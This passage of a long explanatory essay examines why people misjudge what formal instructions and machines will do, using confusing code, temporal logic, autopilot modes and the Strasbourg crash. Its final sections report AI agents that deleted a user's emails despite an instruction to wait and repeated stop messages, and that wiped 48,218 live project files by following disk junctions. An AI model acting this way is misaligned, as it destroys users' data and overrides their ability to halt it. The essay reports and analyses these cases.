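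Finding when the store was fullest requires no arithmetic. The number of people inside rises as long as more are entering than leaving, so the store is fullest when the two lines on the graph cross, at minute 13. But 29 percent of the students chose minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. They seem to have assumed that the total peaks when it is growing fastest.

The same mistake is easy to make with a disk. Suppose a backup program writes 50 gigabytes a day and a cleanup program deletes 10. The disk is nearly full, so the owner cuts the backups to 20 gigabytes a day and expects free space to increase. The disk will keep filling, only more slowly, because the backup program still writes more than the cleanup program deletes.

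Cronin and colleagues tried several ways to make the task easier. They cut the 30 minutes to 12, put the numbers in a table or in sentences, and replaced the store with a bathtub. None of this made a clear difference, although the bathtub group had only 13 people. In another version, 32 undergraduates could leave as soon as they had answered every question correctly, and otherwise had to stay for an hour. On the first try, 16 percent found when the store was fullest. The experimenters told them which answers were wrong, but by the sixth attempt only 81 percent had found it.

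Fischer and Degen, in *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format*, doubt that people misunderstand accumulation itself. They put similar problems into words, with no graphs and few numbers. In one problem, a bathtub with a leaky drain has filled to the desired level, and people had to choose what to do with the tap to keep the water there. Ninety-eight percent correctly chose to close it a little. Across three such problems, people were right 86 percent of the time. Fischer and Degen also found that some people who knew that two flows had to be equal drew them as parallel lines, one above the other, so a graph could hide what they understood.

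This is good evidence that most people grasp the principle, but weaker evidence that they can predict what a system will do, because the questions offered three possible answers and drew attention to the relevant flows. The disk's owner has a backup schedule and some file sizes, which are more like the department store figures. Nobody prompts the owner to compare the amount written with the amount deleted, and people who understand the principle may not think to apply it.

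### Writing programs that can be checked

Many engineers would reply that they don't need to predict arbitrary programs, because they can choose to write ones that are easy to check. For example, if they allow only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed in advance, they know that every loop must end without having to solve the halting problem.

Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, is less strict. Its checker can often prove that a loop ends, and when it can't, the programmer supplies a "decreases" clause, which names a quantity that gets smaller on every pass and can't fall forever. In a loop that subtracts 1 from `n` until it reaches zero, that quantity is `n`. For the rule that takes 27 to 82, `n` doesn't work because it sometimes grows. To verify that this loop always ends, a programmer would have to find another quantity that provably shrinks on every pass from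 any starting number, which would prove the Collatz conjecture.

The reply is logically sound, but a checker that always gives a verdict and never approves a program that could run forever must also reject some programs that would have stopped. Otherwise, it would be equivalent to HALTS. Checking also requires human work. According to Dafny's post *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the clauses that guide the checker require a knowledge of logic that most software developers don't have, and the proofs for CompCert, a compiler that translates human-readable code into machine code, are eight times as long as the compiler itself. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert among the most notable successes of this approach.

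### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

Language models have since made such proofs much easier to produce. In a machine-checked proof, every step is written in a formal language, and a separate program, the proof checker, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the ones before. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this suits language models well, because if a model makes something up, the checker will reject the proof and the model can try again. People have to trust only the checker, which is small.

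In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported doing this for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the libraries and, according to *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026), also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*). That is too many for anyone to read, but the checker makes reading them unnecessary.

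The libraries came from a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. However many inputs such a test tries, it can miss one that causes a crash, while a proof can cover every input at once. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 specific entry points into the libraries and show that, for any input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program will exit normally, without crashing or misusing memory.

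A guarantee that a program won't crash covers every possible run, including runs that nobody will ever try, and no amount of tracing could establish that. But the guarantee concerns only one property, and people learn very little from it about what the program will do instead of crashing.

People also have to judge whether the proofs apply to their own situation. The proofs describe a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, so people have to decide whether the model matches the real machine closely enough. They also have to decide whether larger inputs or other ways of using the library matter.

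Above all, people have to choose what to prove. The command `find . -delete -name "*.old"` can delete everything in a folder and exit normally, so a proof that it never crashes would not rule out that loss. Someone could instead prove that `find` always works exactly as its manual describes, but for the user who complained in 2022, that would have proved that the command would delete the files.

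## Misreading formal instructions

In the programming language C, the instruction `printf("%d", 013)` prints 11, though many programmers expect 13. A zero in front of a whole number means that the number is in base 8, where `13` is one eight and three ones. These programmers misread the instruction even though C's definition gives it only one meaning.

People who know the Collatz rule can follow each step and still not foresee the sequence it produces from 27. Someone who reads `013` in C as thirteen has misread the notation, and can be wrong even if all their later calculations are correct. Explaining the notation should distinguish the two problems, because a person who only misread it should then get the right answer. But one person can have both. *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code* (Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues, 2020) describes a student who guessed that C ignores the leading zero.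 After the researcher told him that the zero meant base 8, he added one and eight and wrongly answered 9.

### Small patterns that programmers misread

In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) asked 73 people what short C programs would print. From the winners of a contest for deliberately confusing programs, they had collected 19 patterns that they suspected might confuse readers. For each program with a pattern, they wrote a plainer one that did the same thing, then compared how often people answered correctly for each version. Fifteen of the 19 patterns led to significantly more wrong answers. Numbers like `013` had the largest effect, lowering the share of correct answers by 60 percentage points compared with the plain `11`. The smallest of the 15 effects was a 10-point drop for conditions like `if (4 % 2)`, which rely on C's rule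 that zero counts as false and any other number as true.

Another of the 15 patterns looks like this:

```
#define M1 64 - 1
V1 = M1 * 2;
```

A reader who takes `M1` as a name for 63 will expect `V1` to be 126. But C replaces `M1` with the characters `64 - 1` before it calculates anything, so the second line becomes `V1 = 64 - 1 * 2`. Multiplication comes first, so the result is 62. As with `*old*` in a file command, the reader is thinking of what the characters stand for, while the software works on the characters themselves.

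The researchers then gave 43 people four whole programs from the contest, some with the patterns and some without. With the patterns removed, people gave up a quarter as often and were five times as likely to get all the output right. These programs won prizes for being confusing, so they aren't typical, but the patterns are common elsewhere too. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) reports one every 23 lines, on average, in 14 major C and C++ projects. Gopstein and colleagues also found popular style guides that recommend some of the patterns.

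In *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, Langhout and Aniche (2021) repeated the experiment in another language with 132 computer science students, most of them in their first year. The table shows four of the seven patterns that made a significant difference. Each percentage covers two or three short programs.

| Java code | A likely misreading | What it does | Wrong answers | Wrong answers, plainer version |
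|---|---|---|---|---|
| `V1 = 013` | `V1` is 13 | `V1` is 11 | 80% | 45% |
| `V1 = (int) 1.99f` | Rounds to 2 | Drops the fraction, giving 1 | 57% | 5% |
| `V1 = V2++` | `V1` gets the increased value | `V1` gets the old value, then `V2` goes up by one | 55% | 9% |
| `if (V1) F1(); F2();` | `F2` runs only if `V1` is true | `F2` always runs | 41% | 13% |

The row for `013` shows that misreading is hard to measure on its own. In the C experiment, the plainer version was `11`, so anyone who recognized base 8 but couldn't convert the number also counted as confused. The plainer Java version, `Integer.parseInt("13", 8)`, gives the base explicitly, and students still got it wrong 45 percent of the time. This suggests that much of the trouble with `013` comes from the conversion, or from not knowing `parseInt`, although these figures rest on only about 20 answers each.

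When students compared the two versions side by side, eight called the longer one more confusing and five picked `013`. This makes sense if `013` looks like thirteen, because then readers have no reason to be careful. Bergum, Maurer and colleagues (2024), in *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity*, found something similar with 24 people and a range of Java patterns. Participants gave the right output for 88 percent of the plain programs and 70 percent of the confusing ones. Yet they spent only about a second longer on the confusing programs, and rated 82 percent of them easy, compared with 86 percent of the plain ones.

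One of their examples depends on indentation:

```
boolean V1 = true;
boolean V2 = false;
int R = 3;
if (V1)
    if (V2)
        R = R + 2;
else
    R = R + 4;
```

The layout suggests that `else` belongs to the first `if`. If it did, the last line would not run, because `V1` is true, and `R` would stay at 3. But Java ignores indentation and attaches `else` to the nearest `if`, which tests `V2`. Since `V2` is false, the last line runs and `R` becomes 7. The paper's explanation swaps these two answers, perhaps because of a misprint in the starting values. Bergum and colleagues also mention a bug involving misleading indentation that left secure connections on Apple's iOS open to attack.

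People can give a wrong answer without misreading the pattern under test. In the think-aloud study, 14 programmers explained their reasoning as they worked. They made 17 errors, of which only 10 came solely from the pattern the researchers meant to test. Some students, for example, got `0 && 1 || 2` ("0 and 1, or 2") wrong because they didn't know that C counts 2 as true, although the program was supposed to test whether they knew the order of operations.

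People can also be right by luck. A professional author of a C++ library thought that C applies "and" and "or" from left to right, but it applies "and" first. The two rules give the same answer for `0 && 1 || 2`, but for `2 || 1 && 0` his rule gives false and C's gives true. Experiments that only check the output would have counted him as understanding the rule.

Somebody unsure about a line of code can now ask a language model to explain it, but the model may misread it too. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor, 2026) reports a small pilot study in which free versions of popular models were asked to predict the output of C++ programs. ChatGPT got five out of five right when the numbers were in decimal and two out of five when they were in forms like `013`. When the models explained such code in words, 90 percent of their explanations were correct, and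 the errors came from reading base-8 numbers as decimal. `V2++` and the order of operations often confuse people, but they did not affect the models' predictions.

### Rules about what happens over time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for rules about what happens over time. Engineers use it to check software and plan what robots do. It treats a run of a system as an endless series of moments. A formula applies only to the first moment unless the writer adds an operator that refers to later ones.

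| Formula | Exact meaning |
|---|---|
| `Red` | The red light is on at the first moment |
| `next(Red)` | It is on at the second moment |
| `always(Red)` | It is on at the first moment and every later one |
| `eventually(Red)` | It is on at the first moment or at least one later one |
| `Red until Green` | Green is on at some moment, and red is on at every moment before that |

Suppose someone wants a signal to turn green immediately after red and writes `Red => next(Green)`, where the arrow means "if … then". A signal that is off at the first moment, turns red at the second and then stays red forever satisfies this formula, because the formula tests only the first moment, when the signal isn't red. The person should have written `always(Red => next(Green))`, which applies the same test at every moment. The stuck signal fails that test at the second moment, because it is red and doesn't turn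 green next.

In English, "if the light is red, it turns green next" sounds like a general rule, but in linear temporal logic (LTL) it applies only to the first moment unless "always" is added. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found that leaving out "always" was the most common error when people translated English into LTL. They first collected typical errors from 90 students on a university logic course, then tested three more groups.

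| | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in turning a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Errors in turning English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

All the researchers had come across LTL before, and most worked in formal methods, the field that uses such logics to check systems. Some of them still read an "always" into formulas that didn't contain one.

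People misread the word "until" for a similar reason. Someone who says "I'll wait until the bus comes" hasn't promised that there will be a bus. In LTL, `Red until Green` requires green to come on at some point, so a light that stays red forever violates the formula. About half of the 57 students got this wrong, and so did nine of the 11 who were thinking aloud. Others thought that red had to go off when green came on, which the formula doesn't require.

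The cause of another error is less clear. When asked to write that the red light is on at exactly one moment, several people, including four of the researchers, wrote formulas like `eventually(Red and next(always(not Red)))`. This formula is true whenever red is on at some moment and never again afterwards, so it allows the light to flash many times before the last flash. Greenman and colleagues suspect that these people read "eventually" as picking out the first red moment. But someone who understood "eventually" correctly could have written the same formula because they failed to work out its consequences and didn't consider a light that had already flashed.

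Some errors came from ambiguous English. "Blue will turn on" can mean that blue is on at some point or that it goes from off to on, and 18 of the students' answers fitted a reading that the researchers hadn't intended. The surveys also told students to check only the grammar of their formulas, whereas engineers normally have tools that can show a formula's effects. But a tool can miss a misunderstanding that someone builds into both the system and the rule, because the two will agree.

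### Judging whether rules are safe

People also have to judge whether rules written by someone else, or by a learning system, are good enough. Researchers often say that formal logic makes this easy. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret rules in temporal logic. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors.

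They ran their own test using signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that can also express measurements and time limits. The 62 participants included members of the public and people from formal methods research groups. Each saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag, in which blue robots had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into a red robot. Each situation came with a set of rules for the blue team. The rules were valid only if every plan that obeyed them would win.

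Suppose the rules require a blue robot to reach the flag and return within 20 moves. One plan goes around the red robot and wins. Another obeys the same rules but takes a shortcut and runs into the red robot. The rules are therefore invalid, because not every plan that obeys them wins.

Participants could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could satisfy them, or that they allowed blue to lose. On average they got 45 percent right. Guessing at random would have scored 33 percent, and approving every rule set without reading it would have scored about 50 percent, because half of them were valid.

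Participants approved rules more often than not, whether the rules were valid or allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Wrongly approving a rule is the worse kind of error when checking a real robot, because the missed cases are the ones in which the robot comes to harm. Participants had some reason to be careful, since they earned an extra 67 cents for each correct answer and there was a $25 bonus for getting the most right, but a wrong approval cost them no more than any other wrong answer.

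The 45 percent figure shows that people are poor at this task, but not how often they fail because they misread STL. Each set of rules appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three formats, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main problem. A person who stops after finding one winning plan may have understood every rule but not checked enough plans.

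### If this, then that

Far more people write rules for their lamps and heaters than write temporal logic. Services such as IFTTT (short for "if this, then that"), which let people link a trigger to an action, had millions of users by 2015. Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, argue that this format looks simple but hides an important difference between events, which happen at a moment, and states, which last.

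In the rule "if it is dark and I am home, turn on the hall light", both conditions are states. One system might switch the light on as soon as both are true, whichever became true first. Another might treat nightfall as an event and check only then whether the person is home, so someone who gets back at midnight would find the hall dark.

Actions also differ in how they end. Sending a message takes a moment, and a coffee machine stops by itself when the coffee is ready, but a light stays on until something turns it off. A person who thinks of the rule as "the light is on while I'm home" will expect the light to go off when they leave, although the rule contains no instruction to turn it off. In two studies, Huang and Cakmak found that people interpreted such rules inconsistently and made errors when they wrote their own.

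Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, identified ten kinds of bug in trigger-action rules, including timing errors and cases where users expected something else. They showed 153 people online ready-made rules, half of which had bugs, and asked what the rules would do. For most of the ten kinds, people found the behavior harder to predict when the bug was present.

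These rules are a less clear case of misreading than `013`, whose meaning anyone can look up in the definition of C. "If it is dark" has no exact meaning until a system's designers choose one, and different designers can reasonably choose differently. The system then applies that meaning consistently, but its users may not be able to tell from the words which meaning was chosen.

### Whether training removes the errors

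Experience seems to help. In the think-aloud study of C, five students made 14 of the 17 errors and nine professionals made the other three. Researchers wrote incorrect LTL formulas less often than students did. But people who are good at this work are also more likely to make a career of it, so these comparisons can't show how much of the difference is due to training.

Short courses look less promising. The 57 students got 47 percent of their formulas wrong after four lectures, a lab session and two assignments. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Rick Vinter on Z, another formal notation, in which short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. In those experiments, years of experience best predicted accuracy. In the robot study, people who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28, where 1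 is perfect). The 13 participants who rated themselves familiar with the field were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

People may misread a notation partly because they already have a meaning in mind and don't know that they need to learn a new one. Greenman and colleagues cite education research suggesting that just telling learners the right meaning rarely corrects a misconception, and that learner-centered activities work better. For trigger-action rules, though, there is some evidence that a plain explanation of how the system evaluates a rule helps people spot rules that won't do what they want.

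The other option is to change the notation. In 2021 the students on the logic course used a language called Electrum, which wrote "next" as `after`. In English, "red after green" means that green comes first. But Electrum treated a space between two terms as "and", so `Red after Green` meant "red now, and green at the next moment". Some students wrote formulas like this and got no warning, because they were valid formulas with a different meaning. The next year's course used `next_state` instead of `after`, which seems to have reduced the confusion. The maintainers of Alloy, the tool on which Electrum is based, agreed to stop treating a space as "and", so that `Red after Green` will produce an error message.

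## Commands whose meaning depends on hidden state

In C, `013` has the same meaning every time a program runs, and anyone can look it up in the language definition. Looking up an input helps less when its meaning depends on the state of the machine. For example, pressing the A key produces "a" or "A" depending on whether Caps Lock is on. A person can know this rule and still mistype a password because they don't know whether Caps Lock is on.

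### Modes, mode errors and automation surprises

Caps Lock puts a keyboard into a different mode. The interface designer Jef Raskin, in *The Humane Interface* (2000), defined modes partly by what the user is attending to. He called an interface modal with respect to a gesture, such as a key press, when two things are true:

1. The current state of the interface is not what the user is attending to.
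2. The interface will respond to the gesture in one of several ways, depending on that state.

By this definition, a keyboard with Caps Lock on is modal for someone who is typing a password and has forgotten that it's on. It wasn't modal a few minutes earlier, when the same person had just pressed Caps Lock to type a heading and was thinking about capitals. The keyboard is in the same state both times, so a designer can't tell from the machine alone whether its modes will mislead anyone.

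A mode error occurs when a person does something in one mode that would be right in another. The writer who typed "edit" and deleted a manuscript made one. An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its user didn't expect. Mode errors often cause such surprises, but a machine can also surprise its user by changing mode while the user does nothing. In the late 1980s the psychologist Earl Wiener surveyed pilots of the Boeing 757, and more than half said its automation still surprised them after over a year of flying it.

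### The crash near Strasbourg

On January 20, 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain on its way to Strasbourg, France, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. *Airbus A320-111*, a page in the US Federal Aviation Administration's accident library, explains how the pilots could have given the autopilot the wrong instruction without noticing.

Pilots of this aircraft could specify a descent as an angle in degrees or, in another mode, as a vertical speed in feet per minute. Both modes used the same knob and the same small window, and a button switched between them. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", while a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33" because the window left off the last two zeros.

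While preparing for the landing, the captain had mentioned a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The aircraft instead descended at about 3,300 feet per minute. The leading explanation is that he entered "33" thinking the autopilot was in angle mode, when it was in vertical speed mode.

The intended rate of descent depends on the aircraft's forward speed. At 150 knots, it would cover about 15,190 feet a minute. A path 3.3 degrees below the horizontal drops 0.0577 feet (the tangent of 3.3 degrees) for every foot forward. The intended rate would therefore be about 875 feet per minute, and the actual descent was nearly four times as fast.

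| | Angle mode (intended) | Vertical speed mode (probably active) |
|---|---|---|
| What the window shows | -3.3 | -33 |
| Rate of descent at 150 knots | 875 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute |
| Angle of descent at 150 knots | 3.3 degrees | about 12 degrees |
| Height 45 seconds after leaving 5,000 feet | about 4,340 feet | about 2,530 feet |

The aircraft hit the mountain at 2,620 feet, about 45 seconds after it began to descend. RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* gives the normal height at that point as 4,300 feet, close to the figure in the table.

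The French commission of investigation judged it "quite probable" that the crew had either confused the two modes or entered the wrong number, and "very improbable" that the control unit had malfunctioned. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) also describes an earlier incident. Nearly seven weeks before the crash, the same captain was flying another A320 when its descent steepened to 5,000 feet per minute, and he had to override the autopilot. The airline and the manufacturer could suggest only a change in the wind or his use of the airbrakes as the cause. This doesn't show that the second aircraft had a fault, but it is a reason to call the mode error probable rather than proven.

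If the pilots did confuse the modes, the instruments in front of them showed the mistake. The window displayed "-33" without a decimal point, and an indicator beside it named the active mode, as did each pilot's main display. But both pilots were concentrating on getting the aircraft back in line, because the controller's directions had brought it in to the left of its expected course. They had never flown together before, communicated badly and left out several of the checks they should have spoken aloud. The captain had 8,806 hours of flying experience, but only 162 in an A320. About 30 seconds into the descent, he said that they needed to watch it. Fifteen seconds later, an automatic voice called out a height of 200 feet. Air Inter had not installed the ground-warning system that most of the world's large airliners carried by then.

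Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* reports that the commission thought the design of the controls could have contributed to the accident. Air traffic and bad teamwork don't explain why the two instructions looked so alike. Later versions of the window show a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300".

### What pilots could not predict

One accident can't show how often pilots lose track of modes, so Nadine Sarter and David Woods ran a simulator study. *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994) describes how 20 experienced airline pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737 through events chosen to expose gaps in their mental models. Part of the test was to make predictions, such as which modes the display would show as the aircraft sped up for takeoff, and when during a landing the go-around mode, which climbs away from the runway,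 would become available.

The pilots could operate the system in standard situations, but many had trouble with both of these predictions. Many also had trouble abandoning a takeoff with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle controls engine power, and if a pilot pulls the levers back without switching it off, it may push them forward again.

*Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent* (2000) describes a later study in which Sarter and Woods had 18 experienced A320 pilots fly a complete simulated flight. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred on this more advanced aircraft. Pilots also had more opportunities to intervene too late, or not at all, when the automation did something unwanted. They could miss an action they hadn't asked for because they had no reason to watch for it.

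These studies were small, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult events, so they don't show how often pilots are wrong on an ordinary flight. But the pilots were professionals who had trained on the aircraft and whose lives would normally depend on it. Ordinary software users have usually had much less training.

### Comparing a machine with its user's model

Some mode errors are predictable from the design. *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002), by the computer scientist John Rushby, shows how to find them and analyzes an incident that Everett Palmer of NASA observed in a flight simulator. A captain had told the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and level off there. On the way up, he turned a wheel that set the rate of climb. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute, and the captain said, "Oops, it didn't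 arm."

In fact, the autopilot had been armed, meaning that it was ready to level off at the chosen height. But as it neared 5,000 feet, it switched to a separate mode for leveling off and was no longer armed. When the captain turned the wheel an instant later, he cancelled the new mode. A simplified version of the machine looks like this, next to a mental model that would lead a pilot to make the same mistake:

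```
THE MACHINE
Climbing, armed --- pilot turns wheel ---> Climbing, armed
Climbing, armed --- nears 5,000 feet ----> Leveling off
Leveling off ------ reaches 5,000 feet --> Holding 5,000 feet
Leveling off ------ pilot turns wheel ---> Climbing, not armed

THE PILOT'S MENTAL MODEL
Climbing, armed --- pilot turns wheel ---> Climbing, armed
Climbing, armed --- reaches 5,000 feet --> Holding 5,000 feet
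```

To find where the two come apart, we can start both in the same state and give them the same events.

| Event | State of the machine | State in the pilot's model |
|---|---|---|
| The climb begins | Climbing, armed | Climbing, armed |
| The aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Leveling off | Climbing, armed |
| The pilot turns the wheel | Climbing, not armed | Climbing, armed |
| The aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | Still climbing | Holding 5,000 feet |

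The states first differ when the aircraft nears 5,000 feet, but the pilot would still correctly predict that it will level off. The prediction becomes wrong only when the pilot turns the wheel. Earlier in the climb, the same movement would have changed only the rate of climb.

Rushby gave descriptions of this kind to a model checker, a program that works through every combination of states that the machine and the mental model can reach. The program looks for a combination in which the pilot expects the aircraft to level off but the machine won't do so. An autopilot has few enough modes for a computer to check them all once someone leaves out the irrelevant details, though most software has too many states to search this way.

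Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann used a related method in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002) to check displays and manuals. They accepted that a user's model can be much simpler than the machine, provided it is right about what the task requires. They looked for three kinds of failure:

- The user's model indicates one mode when the machine is in another.
- The user can trigger a change of mode that the model leaves out.
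- The model includes a change of mode that the machine won't make.

The method can show that a display and manual are inadequate even for a user with perfect memory and reasoning. That user still couldn't correctly predict what the machine will do, because the display and manual leave out necessary information.

A clean result is less informative than a detected problem, because the mental model someone wrote down may not be the one users have, as Norman pointed out about all such descriptions. The method can also pass a display that people don't look at. In the A320, a pilot who read the window and the mode indicators could tell a descent of 3.3 degrees from one of 3,300 feet per minute, so a checker that assumed perfect attention would find no problem.

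### Whether people or displays set the limit

The Strasbourg crash could support either side in a long dispute about automation. Some researchers stress the limits of human attention. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Pilots have to do this kind of watching when an autopilot works well. Raskin thought that people could attend to only one thing at a time, so someone absorbed in a task could easily miss a mode indicator.

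In *The 'Problem' with Automation* (1990), Norman argued that the trouble with automation was poor feedback rather than too much automation. He compared a captain who hands the controls to an autopilot with one who hands them to a copilot. If the aircraft starts pulling to one side, both the autopilot and the copilot can correct for it, but the copilot will probably mention that something seems odd. The autopilot may go on correcting silently until it can't do any more, and the captain then faces a crisis that seems to come without warning.

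The evidence suggests that people can miss or misunderstand the mode even when it is on a screen. Under a special condition, European regulators required the A320's automatic flight system to indicate the active mode, and did not accept the position of the mode button as an indication. Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747 pilots during a simulated flight of about an hour. The pilots watched basic information such as speed and height much more than the mode indicators. They often failed to check that they had selected the right mode or to notice when the automation changed it. Even when they looked, some didn't work out what the mode meant for the aircraft's behavior.

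Abigail Sellen, Gordon Kurtenbach and William Buxton (1992) compared visual and physical feedback in a text editor with one mode for typing and another for commands. A visual signal reduced mode errors, but switching modes with a foot pedal reduced them more. In a second experiment, people were more aware of the mode when they had to hold the pedal down than when it stayed down by itself. Holding something down lets people feel which mode they are in without looking. The Shift key works like the pedal that has to be held, and Caps Lock works like the one that stays down.

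Nikolic and Sarter (2001) found that pilots noticed more automatic mode changes, and responded faster, when the signal appeared in their peripheral vision rather than on the usual small indicator. The peripheral signal disrupted their other visual tasks no more than the usual indicator did. Sklar and Sarter (1999) found a similar benefit from vibrations on the wrist.

People need to understand how a system works as well as notice its current state. In a NASA simulator study by Michael Feary and colleagues (1998), airline pilots who were taught the logic of the system that controls climbs and descents performed better than pilots who weren't. Trained pilots who also had a new display did better still. The display described what the aircraft was doing, such as climbing or descending, instead of naming the control mode.

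These results partly support Norman's view, since mode errors caused by a fixed limit of human attention wouldn't become less common with a different pedal or display. They don't show that good feedback could prevent every mode error. A cockpit with dozens of modes can't signal all of them through touch, and each new signal competes with the others for the pilot's attention.

### An instruction that an agent apparently lost

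An autopilot's designers can list its modes, but an AI agent's state includes its context, the text its language model is currently working from, which can be different every time. In February 2026 this apparently surprised Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to check her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked well on a small test inbox, but when she tried it on her real inbox, the agent started deleting messages. Over three minutes, she used her phone to ask what it was doing, told it not to do that, told it to stop, and finally wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept executing commands until she ran to the computer and stopped it.

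Yue blamed a process called compaction. A language model can work from only a limited amount of text, so when a task produces too much, the surrounding software replaces some of it with a shorter summary. Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that her instruction was lost as a result. If she was right, the case resembles the autopilot that was no longer armed. She expected the agent to wait for her permission, but a large enough inbox could end the wait without any new instruction from her.

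Her earlier success was therefore a poor guide to what the agent would do later. She had tested the same kind of instruction on the same agent, but the test inbox was too small to bring the agent into the state where the instruction would be missing. An approval prompt in the surrounding software wouldn't have depended on whether the summary kept the instruction.

Nobody has established that compaction was the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed something. Agents also overstep while they still have their instructions, as in many of the benchmark runs described in SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after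 Yue sent new messages. The messages may have been queued until the agent finished its current turn, but her account doesn't make clear whether they were.

According to SmarterArticles, when Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait for her approval, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This reply is weak evidence against the compaction theory, because her question had just put the instruction back into the context. The model could have produced the same answer whether or not the instruction was there during the deletions.

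### A folder that led to other files

In another case, the hidden state was on the disk. In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, but Antipov (2026) summarizes it in detail in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*.

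A developer asked an AI coding agent to update a mirror, a separate copy of the project. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the mirror as a testing environment. The existing script couldn't update the copy in place, so the agent wrote a new script to delete the copy first. The copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The new script followed the junctions instead of deleting them, and deleted what it found at the other end, including the developer's working files.

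Suppose a folder called `copy` contains an entry called `data`. If `data` is an ordinary folder, a script that deletes everything inside it will affect only the copy. If `data` is a junction to the real project, the same script will delete the project's files. Someone reading the script might correctly predict the first result without knowing that the second was possible. The Windows `dir` command labels junctions, but a person has to think of checking.

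The developer faced the same difficulty as a pilot who doesn't know which mode is active, because the effect of the command depended on a fact that was missing from the request and easy to overlook in the folder. However, a junction isn't a mode of the agent, and the developer didn't make a mode error, because the agent wrote and ran the deletion script itself.

The numbers in the developer's account are consistent, though Antipov found no independent confirmation of the loss. The script logged 55,550 deletions, and the developer attributed 7,332 of them to the old copy, leaving 48,218 for the live project. The deletions also damaged the project's local version history, which might have helped restore the files, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The agent generated a message telling the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but the script had already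 finished.

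## Instructing a machine as if it were a person

A developer who asks a colleague to update a copy of a project doesn't normally say to keep the original, because the developer knows the colleague already understands that. People leave out most of what they mean when they talk to each other. This works so well that they may do the same with machines that can't fill in the rest.

### How people manage with so few words

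The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that conversation depends on what he called the cooperative principle. Speakers and listeners expect each other to say as much as is needed and no more, and to be truthful, relevant and clear. If someone asks whether there is any coffee and hears "there's a shop on the corner", the answer is relevant only if the coffee has run out and the shop sells it, so the listener concludes both. Working out what a speaker means from context and purpose as well as the words is called pragmatic inference.

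Listeners can do this because they share common ground with the speaker, the psychologist Herbert Clark's term for knowledge that people share and know they share. Tenenberg and Ben-David Kolikant, in *Computer Programs, Dialogicality, and Intentionality*, give the example of two students watching a teacher write "f = ma" on a whiteboard. One can say "I wonder if we'll get tested on this", and the other will know what "this" is. The same student would have to name the formula when talking to somebody who missed the lecture.

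Suppose someone asks a housemate, "Could you water the plants while I'm away?" The housemate takes this as a request, although it is worded as a question about ability. They leave out the plastic fern and the neighbor's window boxes, give the cactus less water than the basil, and skip the balcony after a night of rain. If a pot cracks, they will probably deal with it or send the owner a message. They stop watering when the owner comes home. Most of this is unstated in the request. A timer that opens the tap for ten minutes every morning would water the balcony in a storm and continue after the owner's return, unless somebody had programmed it otherwise.

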